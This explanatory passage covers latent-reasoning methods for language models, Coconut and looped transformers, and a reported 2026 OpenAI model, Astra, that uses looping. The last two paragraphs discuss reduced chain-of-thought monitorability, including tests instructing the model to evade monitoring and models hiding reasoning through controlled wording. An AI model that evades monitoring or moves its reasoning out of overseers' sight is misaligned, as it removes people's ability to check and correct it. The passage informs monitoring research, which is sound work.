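Engineers have tried to let language models reason without words, an approach called latent reasoning. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input, instead of a token chosen from it. A vector could represent both directions at a fork in a maze, whereas a written step has to specify left or right. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that required search, but worse on mathematical word problems. The model still learned from written chains, whose steps were gradually replaced with vectors during training.

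Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, instead repeat part of the network before producing a token. If a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times, each token passes through 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 layers, although the network stores weights for only 60. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model of this kind that did better on reasoning tasks when it looped more times. In the earlier example, doubling the depth would let the model complete 12 instead of six dependent steps in one pass, so it would need to write down one intermediate result instead of three.

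Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model. He cited studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

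OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra said that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The overview did not attribute the decline to looping, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he thought monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A model that still needs the text to reason can become harder to monitor because it controls its wording better. To learn how much Astra deliberates without words, researchers would have to vary the number of loops and see which problems it could solve at each number without writing out the steps.
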